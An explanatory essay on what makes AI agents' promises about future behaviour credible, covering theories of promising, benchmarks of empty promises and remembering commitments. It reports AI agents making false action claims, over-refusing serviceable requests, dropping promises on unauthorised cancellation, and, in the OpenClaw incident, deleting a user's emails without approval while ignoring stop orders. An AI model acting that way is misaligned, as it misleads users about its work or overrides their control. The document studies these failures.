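# What makes an AI agent's promises about its future behaviour credible to users

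## What is an AI agent's promise, and what would make it credible?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as write text. It can search the web, make bookings and send messages, and in many products it keeps working after the user closes the conversation. Agents often say what they will do later. An agent's promise is a commitment to a user to do, or not do, a stated thing in the future. The promise is credible if the user has good reason to expect the agent to keep it, whether or not the user believes it.

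Suppose an assistant tells a traveller, "I will check your flight's price every Friday, and I will never rebook without asking you." The assistant has made a promise to act, which it can break by doing nothing, and a promise to refrain, which it can break only by acting. If it stops running when the traveller closes the window, it will keep the rebooking promise but miss the first Friday's price check.

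### Promising as an act

Philosophers class promising as a speech act, something a person does by speaking, like giving an order or making a bet. The standard analysis is Searle's. *What is a Speech Act?* (1965) sets out nine conditions for a sincere promise. Some apply to any serious talk, such as that the parties share a language and that nobody is joking or acting under threat. Others are specific to promising. The speaker must describe a future act of his own and intend to do it. The hearer must want the act, and the speaker must believe that he does. It must not already be obvious that the speaker would do it anyway. Finally, the speaker must intend his words to put him under an obligation.

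For Searle, acts include refraining and doing something repeatedly, so both of the assistant's promises have the right form. Nobody can promise that somebody else will act, so the assistant can promise to chase a refund of a fare difference but not that the airline will pay it. Because of the condition about obviousness, a promise can also cause alarm. In Searle's example, a happily married man who promises his wife not to leave her in the coming week would alarm her more than reassure her. A traveller who had never imagined an assistant rebooking flights on its own initiative might react similarly to the second promise.

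Searle's account includes ability only through the speaker's beliefs. He thought that intending to do something already entails thinking it possible, so he did not list ability separately. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) draws on his later work for a stronger requirement, that the speaker must be able to perform the promised act. This difference rarely matters for humans, because people mostly know what they can do. But an assistant that promises to do something on Friday may have no means of running then, and its instructions may not mention this. Tang and colleagues call such a promise an empty commitment, however sincere it sounds.

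Philosophers disagree about whether a language model intends anything, and intention matters a good deal in Searle's account of promising. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models cannot learn causal relations, that understanding other minds takes causal understanding, and that a system without it cannot perform speech acts. If that is right, the assistant's sentence only resembles a promise. The argument depends heavily on its claim about causal learning, which is a claim about what a fast-changing technology can do. *AI assertion*, which considers whether AI systems can state things, proposes a different test that requires, among other things, that the speaker be open to sanction by those it deals with. Searle held that a liar who promises still promises, because the liar takes responsibility for intending the act, but this still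 requires a speaker capable of taking responsibility.

T. M. Scanlon's rival account locates the wrong of breaking a promise in defeating an expectation one has invited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sets out the conditions. One person leads another to expect something, knows that the other wants to be assured of it, and aims to give that assurance, and both are aware of all this. The first person must then do the thing unless the other consents to its not being done or there is some special justification. This account only partly fits AI agents. The user does form an expectation, but Scanlon's principle also refers to the promiser's intentions and aims, which an agent may not have. The user can still be harmed, as when a traveller stops watching fares because the assistant said it would watch them, and it then doesn't. The blame plausibly falls on the company,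 which has intentions of the ordinary kind and put the assistant in front of travellers so that they would rely on it.

Critics have long accused expectation theories of circularity. People normally trust a promise because the promiser is now under an obligation and decent people meet their obligations. But if the obligation exists only once the hearer trusts the promise, the hearer cannot use it as a reason for trusting. This puzzle about where obligation comes from is also a practical problem for the traveller, because the words alone give her no grounds for expecting a price check, and she may have no settled view of the assistant's character to rely on instead. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that "the bonds of words are too weak to bridle mens ambition" unless people fear some power that can compel them.

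### The commitment as a public record

Computer scientists who study systems of many interacting programs defined commitments without referring to minds. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, insisted that one judges whether a party has met a commitment by looking at the world, not inside any agent. Fornara and Colombetti (2002), in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, gave an engineering reason for this. Programs from different vendors cannot be designed around strong assumptions about each other's internal reasoning, so a commitment between them has to be a public object that anyone can inspect and find fulfilled or violated. Likewise, a user who is unsure whether her assistant has intentions can still judge its promise to check a price by whether it did so.

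Tang and colleagues write a commitment as a tuple, c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩. Once the condition φ holds, the debtor x owes the creditor y the action α within the time window δ, unless a release ρ ends the commitment. The traveller's two promises fit this form as follows.

| Part | Price promise | Rebooking promise |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor (x) | the assistant | the assistant |
| Creditor (y) | the traveller | the traveller |
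| Condition (φ) | it is Friday | the traveller has not agreed to a change |
| Action (α) | look up the fare | leave the booking alone |
| Window (δ) | some moment that day, every week until departure | every moment until departure |
| Release (ρ) | the traveller calls off the checks | the traveller gives up her right to a say |

Several of these entries are guesses, because the assistant did not specify them. It gave no end date and did not say whether it would tell the traveller what the check found. "Without asking you" could mean that the assistant will wait for a yes, or only that it will send a question. Under the second reading, the assistant could send a message at 3 a.m., make a new booking at 3.05 while the traveller was asleep, and still have kept its promise.

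A promise's time window affects when a user can tell whether it has been kept. Fornara and Colombetti distinguish statements that must become true at some moment in an interval from statements that must stay true throughout it. A promise to check prices every Friday is of the first type, and the traveller learns each week whether the assistant has kept it. The promise not to rebook without approval is of the second type. A single unapproved change breaks it immediately, but nobody can say it has been fulfilled until the plane leaves. After two months without a rebooking, the traveller cannot tell whether the assistant would never rebook without approval or has not yet come across a fare that would lead it to do so.

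Singh distinguishes release, where the creditor (or the group whose rules govern the dealing) lets the debtor off, from cancellation, where the debtor withdraws under whatever policy the group has. An assistant that announces in June that it can no longer check fares is cancelling its promise. Announcing this is better than staying silent, but whether the assistant may cancel depends on the terms. Fornara and Colombetti are stricter and let only the creditor cancel.

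Current models do not reliably handle attempts to cancel their promises. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated a workplace channel in which an assistant promises one person to do something once a condition is met, and someone later cancels the promise. They hold that only the person owed, or someone authorised by that person or by the operator's policy, can cancel it, regardless of rank. With no policy in its instructions, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs where an unauthorised colleague directly cancelled it. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, tended to make the opposite error, and went ahead in 69% of runs where the person owed directly cancelled. Adding one paragraph of policy on who may cancel nearly eliminated gpt-6.1-sol's error but did not reduce Qwen3.5-9B's, apparently because the smaller model lost track of the cancellation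 after acknowledging it. So if the traveller shares a booking with a friend, and the friend writes "just take the cheaper one", whether the agent keeps its promise to the traveller may depend on operator instructions she has never seen.

### Who is the "I"?

The table names "the assistant" as debtor, but that could refer to at least four things. The provider is the company that trains or serves the model. The operator is the business or person that deploys an agent built on the model, here perhaps a travel company. The model is the trained network itself, which may be answering many other people at the same time. The running agent is the model together with the instructions, tools and stored notes that serve this one traveller.

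The operator, the provider and the running agent control different things. The Friday check depends on scheduling software that the operator runs or rents. The rebooking promise depends on the access the operator has given the agent to the booking system and on how the provider trained the model to treat instructions. The provider may never learn that anyone promised anything. The running agent said the words, but it owns nothing and can lose its tools overnight.

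One response is that the chatbot speaks as a proxy, so the promise belongs to a person or company behind it. A promise commits a particular speaker to a particular hearer, and Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that the proxy account cannot supply the responsible speaker. Responsibility then seems to fall on the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility. The traveller only needs to know which party can make the Friday check happen and which will answer for it if it doesn't. Courts can settle the second question without deciding whether chatbots speak.

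### How an agent is put together

An AI agent is built around a model, a very large set of numbers used to turn input text into output text. The model does nothing between requests, not even keep track of time. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time, which includes the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any searches. When the window fills up, many systems automatically replace older text with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary can easily keep "user is flying to Lisbon in May" but leave out "never rebook without asking".

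Tools are functions the model can call, such as a fare search, a booking form or a scheduler that restarts the agent at a set time. Persistent memory is information that the system stores outside the model and retrieves in later sessions. Continual learning changes the model itself based on experience after deployment. An assistant that recalls a seat preference is normally reading a stored note, and its model has not changed.

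The price check goes roughly as follows. On Friday the scheduler starts the agent, and software assembles a fresh context from the operator's instructions, the stored task and perhaps some saved notes. The model reads this, calls the fare search and writes the traveller a message. The Friday agent has the same model as the agent that made the promise on Monday, unless the provider has replaced it, and whatever text the software carried over. If that text doesn't include the rebooking promise, the Friday agent has no way of knowing about it.

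Tang and colleagues reduce all this to four properties of a deployment: whether the agent can act after its turn ends, whether it can arrange for something to happen at a later time or event, whether it remembers anything between sessions, and whether it can hand work to somebody else, for instance by opening a ticket with a human team. A product can have some of these without others. When the traveller returns in three weeks, an assistant with memory but no scheduler might remember promising to check fares without having checked them.

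Consumer assistants gained these parts piecemeal. OpenAI gave ChatGPT memory across conversations in 2024 and scheduled tasks in January 2025. Google added scheduled actions to its Gemini app in June 2025, and Anthropic extended Claude's memory to individual paying subscribers that October. What a particular user gets depends on the plan and the settings, and an operator that builds its own travel assistant on the same models decides for itself what to include. The model often isn't told which of these parts it has. Tang and colleagues observe that deployments give the model descriptions of its tools but almost never information about whether it will run again.

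### Believed, credible, binding

A traveller may believe a promise that isn't credible, as ordinarily happens when a fluent assistant with no scheduler offers to check fares. A promise can also be credible without binding anyone. If a scheduled job has run every Friday for a year, she has good reason to expect it to run next Friday, even if the operator's terms disclaim all responsibility. And a promise can bind, meaning that breaking it would wrong the traveller or give her a claim against someone, even when she has little reason to expect it to be kept. If the travel company must compensate her whenever its unreliable agent misses a check, she has a decent chance of being compensated but little chance of getting the check.

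Users' belief in a promise should match its credibility, and achieving that is a separate problem. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* defines commitment ability as an agent's capacity to give others the same picture of its future behaviour that it has itself. An entirely dependable agent could lack this ability because nobody can tell that it is dependable. Leskelä is writing about advanced AI systems bargaining with one another, but the same doubts apply to a traveller using an AI agent. Humans' shared evolutionary history helps them read each other, whereas large trained networks lack that history and are opaque. Being able to interpret some of a system's decisions is not enough to verify what it will do in a given case.

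The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic answer in the 1950s, when he argued that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up options. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window no longer needs to persuade anyone of his resolve, as long as the other driver sees him do it. An operator can restrict the assistant in a similar way by letting it search fares but requiring the traveller to confirm any purchase. The assistant then can't rebook on its own, so its promise to refrain is credible whatever the model is like, provided the traveller can tell that the restriction exists. This method doesn't work as well for the promise to act, because removing an ability never makes anything happen. The nearest equivalent is to set up the Friday job when making the promise, so that it will run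 without further action by the agent unless something goes wrong.

Giving up options is useful because the plan that is best in advance may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out, a problem economists call time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made this point about economic policy in 1977. A government benefits from promising low inflation, but once people have set wages and prices based on that promise, it has reason to break it and stimulate the economy. People who foresee this don't believe the promise.

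The assistant can be in the same position without any ill will. In March, it gets access to the traveller's booking by promising to ask first. In May, a much lower fare appears for twenty minutes while she is asleep. The agent already has the access, and its instructions to save her money now give it a reason to rebook, perhaps even one she would endorse the next morning. If it keeps its promise, she loses that fare. She may still prefer a rule that sometimes loses her money to an agent that decides for itself when the rule applies, since she can't inspect its judgement while she sleeps.

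What, then, would give her good reason to rely on the two promises? The candidates are these:

- The promise is feasible: something in the agent's tools and schedule can carry it out.
- The agent will remember it, which means that the promise reaches the context window on the right Friday and the model acts on it.
- Keeping it is worth more to the promiser than breaking it, including on the night of the cheap fare.
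- The traveller, or someone acting for her, can check what the agent did.
- A breach has consequences for a party that cares about them.
- The promise is stable under change, so that it survives a new model, further learning or a rewritten set of instructions.

The traveller doesn't need all six equally for both promises. If the booking system refuses any purchase she has not confirmed, it hardly matters whether the agent remembers its promise to ask or gains by breaking it, and the refusal still applies if the model is replaced. The Friday check has no comparable safeguard, so something has to start the agent every week, the agent has to know why it was started, and the traveller has to be able to find out when the check didn't run.

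## Can the agent do what it promises?

If an assistant with no scheduler promises to check a fare on Friday, it is already clear that it will miss the check. Tang and colleagues built their study of empty commitments around this fact. Anyone who knows what tools an agent has and when it runs can identify an empty promise from a single reply, whereas detecting a broken promise requires watching what the agent does later.

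### The feasibility test

A promise is feasible if some sequence of steps open to the agent would carry out the promised action when its condition holds and within its time window. Tang and colleagues distinguish three ways of failing this test:

- A capability failure, where no tool performs the action. An agent without email says "I'll email you the summary", or an agent without persistent memory says "I'll remember that next time".
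- A temporal failure, where the action falls at a time when the agent isn't running and it has no means of scheduling anything. The usual case is a plain chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow".
- An agentive failure, where somebody else has to act and the agent has no way of passing the job on. A support bot that cannot open a ticket says "A colleague will call you back today".

The test applies only to promises that need the agent to run again without a new message from the user. "Once you send the file, I'll review it" needs no scheduler, because sending the file starts the agent again.

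An agent that passes the test can keep its promise, but it still has to use the tools it has, such as a scheduler. A feasible promise is anchored if the agent makes the enabling tool call in the same turn, for instance by creating the reminder and then saying "I'll remind you at 9 am". If it says this without creating the reminder, the promise is unanchored, and at 9 am the user is no better off than with an empty promise. A model can also claim that it has already acted, writing "Done! Reminder set for 9 am" when it has called no tool, which Tang and colleagues call a false action claim.

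### How often models fail it

Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that invite an answer like "I'll get back to you". They cover reminders, watching for an event, callbacks from a person, delivering something later and remembering something for next time. The models answered each request in five setups. One had no tools, and another had a clock, a calculator and a document search, none of which lets an agent do anything later. The other three each added one ability to those basic tools, either scheduling, memory across sessions or handing work to a human team, so the effect of each ability can be seen separately.

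In half of the runs, the model's instructions did not mention when it would run or what it would remember. Tang and colleagues consider this the realistic case. In the other half, a short paragraph gave this information. The models played either a generic assistant or a support agent for a utility company.

The main experiment used four open-weight (freely downloadable) models that are small by current standards, at 8 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. A separate run tested GPT-6.1 Sol, a far more capable commercial model, under the same conditions. GPT-6.1 Sol also helped label the replies. It extracted the promises without seeing the setup and answered five yes-or-no questions about each reply. Tang and colleagues applied fixed rules to determine whether the promises were feasible and anchored. A reply failed if it contained an empty promise,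 an unanchored promise or a false action claim.

These are the failure rates of the four small models as a generic assistant:

| Setup | Nothing stated | Facts stated |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% | 25.0% |
| Basic tools | 32.8% | 19.5% |
| Basic tools and scheduling | 14.8% | 14.7% |
| Basic tools and memory | 28.8% | 22.6% |
| Basic tools and human team | 23.7% | 15.4% |

With no tools and nothing stated, 37.2% of replies contained an empty promise and another 8.7% claimed an action that never happened. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 to 59.7% for Ministral 3. In 41.2% of replies, the models openly declined or told the user how to arrange the thing herself, a good answer that Tang and colleagues call a deferral. So these models can recognise that they won't be able to act later, but not reliably.

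Under the same conditions, GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies and deferred in 81.6%. It made no false action claims in any setup.

Adding an ability removed the failures it addresses but not the others. Temporal failures made up 54.8% of the small models' promises when they had no tools and 0.2% when they had a scheduler, but the models with a scheduler still promised to send emails and remember preferences. With memory and no scheduler, 59.5% of promises were still temporal failures. Promises that a colleague or team would do something were more common in the support role. Without tools, they made up 27.3% of the support agent's promises, compared with 1.3% of the generic assistant's.

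Requests to remember something were the hardest. Without tools, the small models failed on 82% of them, compared with 19% of requests to watch for an event. This is probably largely because "I'll remember that" is an ordinary way of agreeing. With a memory tool, 10.4% of all replies still stated that something had been saved when the model had saved nothing.

Unanchored promises are rarer. At first count, 16.4% of the small models' feasible promises that needed a scheduler call came without one. More than half of these were in replies such as "What time tomorrow would you like me to remind you?", where the model was reasonably waiting for a detail. Without those replies, the rate was 7.6% with a scheduler, 8.6% with memory and 2.3% with a human team. For GPT-6.1 Sol with a scheduler, it was 1.2% (confidence interval 0 to 4.0%). Tang and colleagues conclude that promises without the enabling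 call remain in every model. That is a little strong, since Gemma made none with a scheduler once those replies were excluded, and GPT-6.1 Sol's interval includes zero. The problem clearly persists in some small models, but in frontier models it is either rare or gone.

A model's caution without tools poorly predicted its behaviour with them. Llama failed in half of its replies without tools, but with a scheduler it backed 77.1% of its replies with a scheduler call, far more than any other small model. Qwen3.5 and Gemma declined more carefully without tools, but they also declined 15.0% and 9.3% of the requests that the scheduler could serve. Tang and colleagues call this over-refusal and report it beside every failure rate, because a model could avoid empty promises by refusing everything.

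### Three ways of fixing it

The fix that takes the least compute is to tell the model the facts about its runtime. For an agent with no tools, the added paragraph begins "You run only when the user sends a message" and contains no advice. The next fix also directs the model to call the right tool now or say plainly that it can't help. The third fix, which takes the most compute, runs the checker on every finished reply. If the checker flags a failure, the same model rewrites the reply to remove any promise or claim that no tool call supports.

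Tang and colleagues compared each fix with the same small models under unchanged instructions. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Fix | Failures, no tools (from 45.9%) | Failures, with scheduler (from 14.8%) | Over-refusal, with scheduler (from 6.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give directives | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

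No fix can cause over-refusal in the setup without tools, because the agent couldn't have met any of the requests. When the agent has a scheduler, directives look like a poor trade-off. They prevent about four failures per hundred replies but add roughly nine refusals per hundred requests the agent could have served. Rewriting does better on both counts, although it raised over-refusal by 5.0 points in the memory setup and needs an extra check on every reply. Its advantage may also be somewhat inflated, because the same checker chooses which replies to rewrite and scores the results. Some of the measured gain probably comes from replies that the checker wrongly flagged.

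Rewriting the reply also doesn't change the tool calls. If the traveller's assistant promises a Friday check but doesn't schedule it, the rewritten reply will tell her that it hasn't arranged one. She can then set her own alarm, but she still doesn't get the check, even though the scheduler was available. An operator could instead send the reply back to the assistant with an instruction to make the missing call. Tang and colleagues did not try this fix.

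Stating the facts helps much more when the model has no tools than when it has a scheduler. Without tools, the model is wrong about its own situation, and once told that it won't run again, it only has to write a different sentence. With a scheduler, the tool's description is already in the context window, so the paragraph stating the facts adds little information. A good reply also requires an action, and a model can write "I'll remind you at 9 am" without producing the call that would create the reminder. Neither the facts nor the directives, which named the tool and ordered the model to use it, lowered the rate of unanchored promises, so a lack of information is not a sufficient explanation. Tang and colleagues think the model itself would have to change.

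The average also obscures differences between types of request. When the agent has a scheduler, many of the remaining failures are on requests the scheduler can't handle, especially requests to remember something. Across both roles, stating the facts lowered the failure rate on those requests from 62% to 50%, but the rate rose slightly on requests for reminders and requests to watch for events.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

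The requests are all in English and each gets a single reply, so the user can't ask "Did you actually set that?" Of the 293 requests, 153 come from handwritten templates. Without tools, the small models failed on 51.7% of these, compared with 26.2% of requests adapted from voice-assistant commands and 12.0% of those from a customer-support collection. Tang and colleagues also searched two large public collections of chatbot conversations for suitable requests, but none passed their review. People in those conversations almost never asked a chatbot to do something later.

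The checker makes mistakes, mostly by reading a deferral or a clarifying question as an empty promise. Human annotators agreed with 69% of the failures it flagged, in a sample that Tang and colleagues had deliberately filled with promises. It caught 92% of the failures that the annotators found. Excluding every disputed flag and adding nothing for missed failures lowers the overall failure rate from 45.9% to 31.5%, and leaves a rate of 18.0% for voice-assistant requests alone, which is still high for something people rely on.

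The exact figure of 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol deserves little weight, because the model judged its own replies and ran at different settings from the others. The frontier model is probably still much better, since only a very lenient judge could produce a tenfold gap by itself.

Providers can measure such failures in real use, and OpenAI has published a related figure for how often its models tell a user that they are working in the background when they are not. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports a rate of 8.3 per 100,000 assistant turns for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, or about one in 12,000, compared with 16.0 per 100,000 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Before looking at the GPT-5.4 outcomes, the researchers had forecast a rate of 12.1 by replaying old conversations with the new model. They correctly predicted a decrease but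 somewhat overestimated the new rate.

These rates are far lower than the benchmark's, but the two are not directly comparable. Most ChatGPT turns involve no request for later action, whereas every turn in the benchmark does. The category is also narrower, covering claims to be working now rather than promises to do something tomorrow. And the sample excluded business accounts on the Enterprise plan, software built on OpenAI's models and the coding agent Codex, where long-running work is probably more common. One in 12,000 is therefore not a reliable estimate of the risk for a traveller who asks for weekly fare checks.

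Outsiders would struggle to produce a better estimate. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether public conversations could stand in for OpenAI's private ones. They list "promising background tasks" among six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents. For those six, the errors in the predicted rates were about 37 times larger than for the other kinds. They link this gap to how little agentic work the public conversations contain.

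### What a scheduler allows in practice

In the benchmark, a setup either has a scheduler or doesn't, but commercial schedulers have conditions that determine which promises are feasible. According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, tasks in Cowork, its agent for office work, normally run remotely and continue while the user's computer is asleep. But a task set to work in a folder on the user's computer runs only while that computer is awake and the Claude app is open.

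Local tasks in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, have the same restriction. Anthropic explains that if the computer sleeps through a scheduled time, the app skips the run. When the computer wakes, the app starts one catch-up run for the most recent time it missed in the past seven days. Suppose the traveller used a local task for her fare check and kept her laptop closed from Thursday night until Sunday evening. The agent would do the Friday check on Sunday, outside the window it promised, when any Friday sale might be over.

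ChatGPT's limits on scheduled tasks depend on the user's plan. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, free accounts can have three active tasks, each running at most once a day in a loose slot such as "morning". Plus subscribers can have five and Pro subscribers fifteen, and eligible paid plans allow runs up to once an hour at exact times. A weekly fare check is possible on all of these plans. Hourly checks can't support a promise to catch any fare that drops for twenty minutes, since the drop could easily begin and end between checks.

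A promise can also be feasible when the agent makes it and become infeasible later. ChatGPT pauses a task if the user deletes or archives the conversation it belongs to, and may pause one that has been inactive. A traveller who clears out old chats in April could stop her fare checks without realising it. Tang and colleagues are right that an empty promise is already empty when the agent makes it, but keeping a feasible one can still depend on the user's laptop, subscription and chat history. An assistant with this information could give the traveller a less impressive but more useful promise, such as "I'll check every Friday as long as your computer is on".

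### The traveller's two promises

The promise "I will check your flight's price every Friday" is a temporal failure if the chatbot making it has no scheduler. The promise is feasible if the chatbot has a scheduler, a fare search and some way of running on Fridays. It becomes anchored when the chatbot creates the weekly task in the same turn as the promise.

The traveller can often check for herself whether the promise is anchored. ChatGPT and Claude Cowork both list tasks on a page called Scheduled, and if no fare check appears there, she has no reason to expect one. She also needs to check that the entry matches the promise. Tang and colleagues checked only that a model called the right kind of tool, so they would have counted a promise to check fares every Friday as anchored even if the model had scheduled a single check for the coming Friday.

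The benchmark doesn't measure promises to refrain, such as "I will never rebook without asking you", because its checker looks only for promises to do something. This promise still meets the definition of feasibility, because an agent can always leave a booking alone. But no ordinary tool call secures that restraint in the way that creating a task secures a future price check.

Permission settings come closest to holding an agent to its promises. Anthropic says that a Cowork user can set a connected tool to "Always ask", and a scheduled task that needs the tool may then wait for the user's answer or finish without it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may need approval for an action that changes outside data, in which case the task pauses until the user reviews it.

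Such settings can also interrupt the Friday check. A local Claude Code task stalls at a permission prompt if nobody is there to answer it. To avoid this, Anthropic suggests running a new task once by hand and choosing "always allow" at each prompt. That is sensible for a fare search, but if the traveller does the same for the booking tool, she removes the prompt that would have stopped an unapproved rebooking.

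The wording of the task also matters, because each scheduled task in Cowork runs as its own session and follows the instructions saved when she created it. If those instructions say "check the Lisbon fare and save me money" but don't tell the assistant to ask first, it may still check the fare but fail to keep its promise to ask before rebooking.

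## Will the agent remember the promise and act on it in time?

Even with a scheduler, a fare search and a saved task, the traveller's assistant still has to act on its promise days after making it. Prospective memory is psychologists' term for the ability to carry out an intention when its time or cue arrives. They distinguish it from retrospective memory, the ability to recall something when asked. Someone who walks past a postbox and forgets to post a letter usually remembers the letter if a friend mentions it that evening.

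*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a four-stage account from psychology to AI agents. The agent forms an intention, maintains it, starts the action at the right moment and carries it out. If plans change in the meantime, the agent must also update or drop the intention. Any of these steps can fail. The agent may never record the promise outside the chat, or the system may lose it. The agent may also follow an outdated version, miss the cue or do the job twice.

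### A rule that existed only in the chat

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from one of her inboxes and told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails without waiting for her approval. Her instruction required the same kind of restraint as the promise not to rebook without asking.

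Willison (2026) reposted Yue's account with a screenshot of the exchange, which shows the agent running commands to search the inbox and trash messages. One command was meant to remove everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, and by 6:03 she had sent two more orders to stop. The commands continued until she ran to the computer and killed the processes. The figure of "hundreds" of emails comes from the agent's apology, quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

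Yue says compaction removed her instruction. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to fill the context window. Her explanation is plausible because the instruction existed only in the chat. VelvetShark's *openclaw memory masterclass* repeats it as fact, but the screenshot doesn't show what the context window held when the deletions began. Losing the instruction also can't explain why the agent ignored new orders to stop. Readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded "stop" message, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Her orders contained other words, so they may not have triggered it.

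When Yue asked afterwards whether the agent remembered the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is only weak evidence against the compaction theory, because her question had just restated the rule. A model that had lost the original instruction could have given the same answer.

An agent that has lost something in compaction may not notice the gap. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a role-playing chat of more than six thousand messages. After a compaction, Claude Opus 5.5 lost events from a few scenes earlier and filled in one of them with a wrong guess.

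### What writing the rule down adds

After the incident, Yue's agent saved a rule to its memory file: show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute. OpenClaw's long-term memory file is ordinary text, which the software loads into the context window at the start of each session. The rule therefore no longer depends on a summary preserving it, and Yue can read it and correct the wording. (Showing that nobody has altered the file since would take tamper-evident storage.)

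The model still has to apply the rule, which means recognising each time that what it is about to do needs approval. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, memory can preserve the context of an approval but "does not enforce policy", and users who need hard limits should rely on approval settings and other software controls. If the file grows too long, OpenClaw loads only a shortened copy.

A promise that nobody deliberately saves is less secure. Before compaction, OpenClaw runs a hidden turn that reminds the model to save important context. The model judges what is important, and compaction goes ahead even if this turn fails. By default the saved text goes into a dated daily note, and only today's and yesterday's notes load automatically when the user starts a new session. If the agent saved its rebooking promise in Monday's note, the promise would not load on Friday unless something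 had copied it to the long-term file. The agent could still search for it, but only if something prompted it to.

A background process does copy material from daily notes to long-term memory. According to OpenClaw's *memory architecture*, it ranks candidates partly by how often the agent has retrieved them and on how many different days. This suits a seat preference but not a promise never to rebook without asking, which might go unretrieved for two months and then matter a great deal one night.

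### Remembering without noticing

An agent can also fail to connect a promise in its context window with what is happening. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,265 tasks. In a typical task, the user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things, and later says "I've arrived". The model should bring up the cello without being asked. For comparison, the researchers also ended the same conversations with a direct question, such as where the cello is.

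GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered the direct questions correctly at least 98% of the time in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It gave unprompted reminders more than 90% of the time when the conversation contained little besides the fact and the cue, but less than 40% of the time at 100,000 tokens. So if the traveller asks, "Do you remember promising to check with me first?" and the assistant says yes, she learns little about what it will do when a cheap fare appears.

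In most of these tasks the user hadn't asked the model to remember anything, which makes them harder than keeping an explicit promise. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a version with GPT-4.1 in which the user asked for a reminder. On tasks like the cello one, success rose from 57.4% to 100%, and in conversations of 40,000 tokens it rose from 31.5% to 80.6%. But when the final message of those longer conversations also contained an unrelated request, success fell to 40.7%. An agent is therefore more likely to forget its promise after a message like "The fare has dropped, and can you find me a hotel near the river?" than after the fare news alone.

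Models that notice more cues also raise more false alarms. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort caught 98.2% of the cues that came without a competing request. In control cases, where the user had already dealt with the problem or it no longer applied, it correctly stayed silent only 43.9% of the time. GPT-4o caught only 62.9% of the cues but stayed silent in 82.7% of controls. An unnecessary reminder about a cello is harmless, but an agent with access to a booking system can also make an unnecessary booking.

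Adding a searchable memory didn't solve the problem. Across all tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 60.0% with the whole conversation in its context window and 51.6% when software retrieved the past messages most similar to the latest one. "I've arrived" is not much like a sentence about a cello, so the search often missed relevant messages. A system that always kept key facts in the context window scored 62.3%, slightly better than the full conversation. This favours keeping promises in a short file that always loads rather than in a large archive.

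### A simulated week

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, July 2026) tests whether agents notice the cue for a task and whether they act at the right time. It is adapted from Virtual Week, a board-game-like test of human prospective memory. The agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, chooses an everyday activity such as pouring coffee, and selects from a menu any postponed tasks that are due. The 81 scored tasks are mixed with 74 decoys. Some cues appear in the scene, but the agent sees others only if it checks a channel such as the clock, email or an appointment portal. Eleven messages during the week cancel, replace or reschedule a task.

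The headline measure, F1, penalises both missed tasks and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of due tasks the agent selected, FP the number of actions it selected that weren't due, and FN the number of due tasks it missed. Suppose ten tasks are due. An agent that selects six of them, misses four and selects two actions that aren't due scores 12 / (12 + 2 + 4), or 67%. An agent that selects all ten and twenty actions that aren't due scores 20 / (20 + 20 + 0), or 50%. An agent that selects four, misses six and selects nothing else scores 8 / (8 + 0 + 6), or 57%.

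Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight configurations. Six of the configurations were live setups, and the other two re-scored the sub-agents' recorded proposals under voting rules. A "nudge" here is a periodic prompt to consider checking the channels, and it doesn't reveal which task is due.

| Configuration | Mean F1 | False alarms, all models | Tasks set on an earlier day | Tasks changed by an update |
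|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 60.0% | 199 | 44.6% | 37.5% |
| Running to-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Nudges if the agent wants them | 65.1% | 178 | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| Nudges every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 32.1% | 44.4% |
| Nudges every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 35.7% | 47.2% |
| Three sub-agents and a coordinator | 45.2% | 273 | 10.7% | 20.8% |

*The last two columns give the share of those tasks that agents completed on time.*

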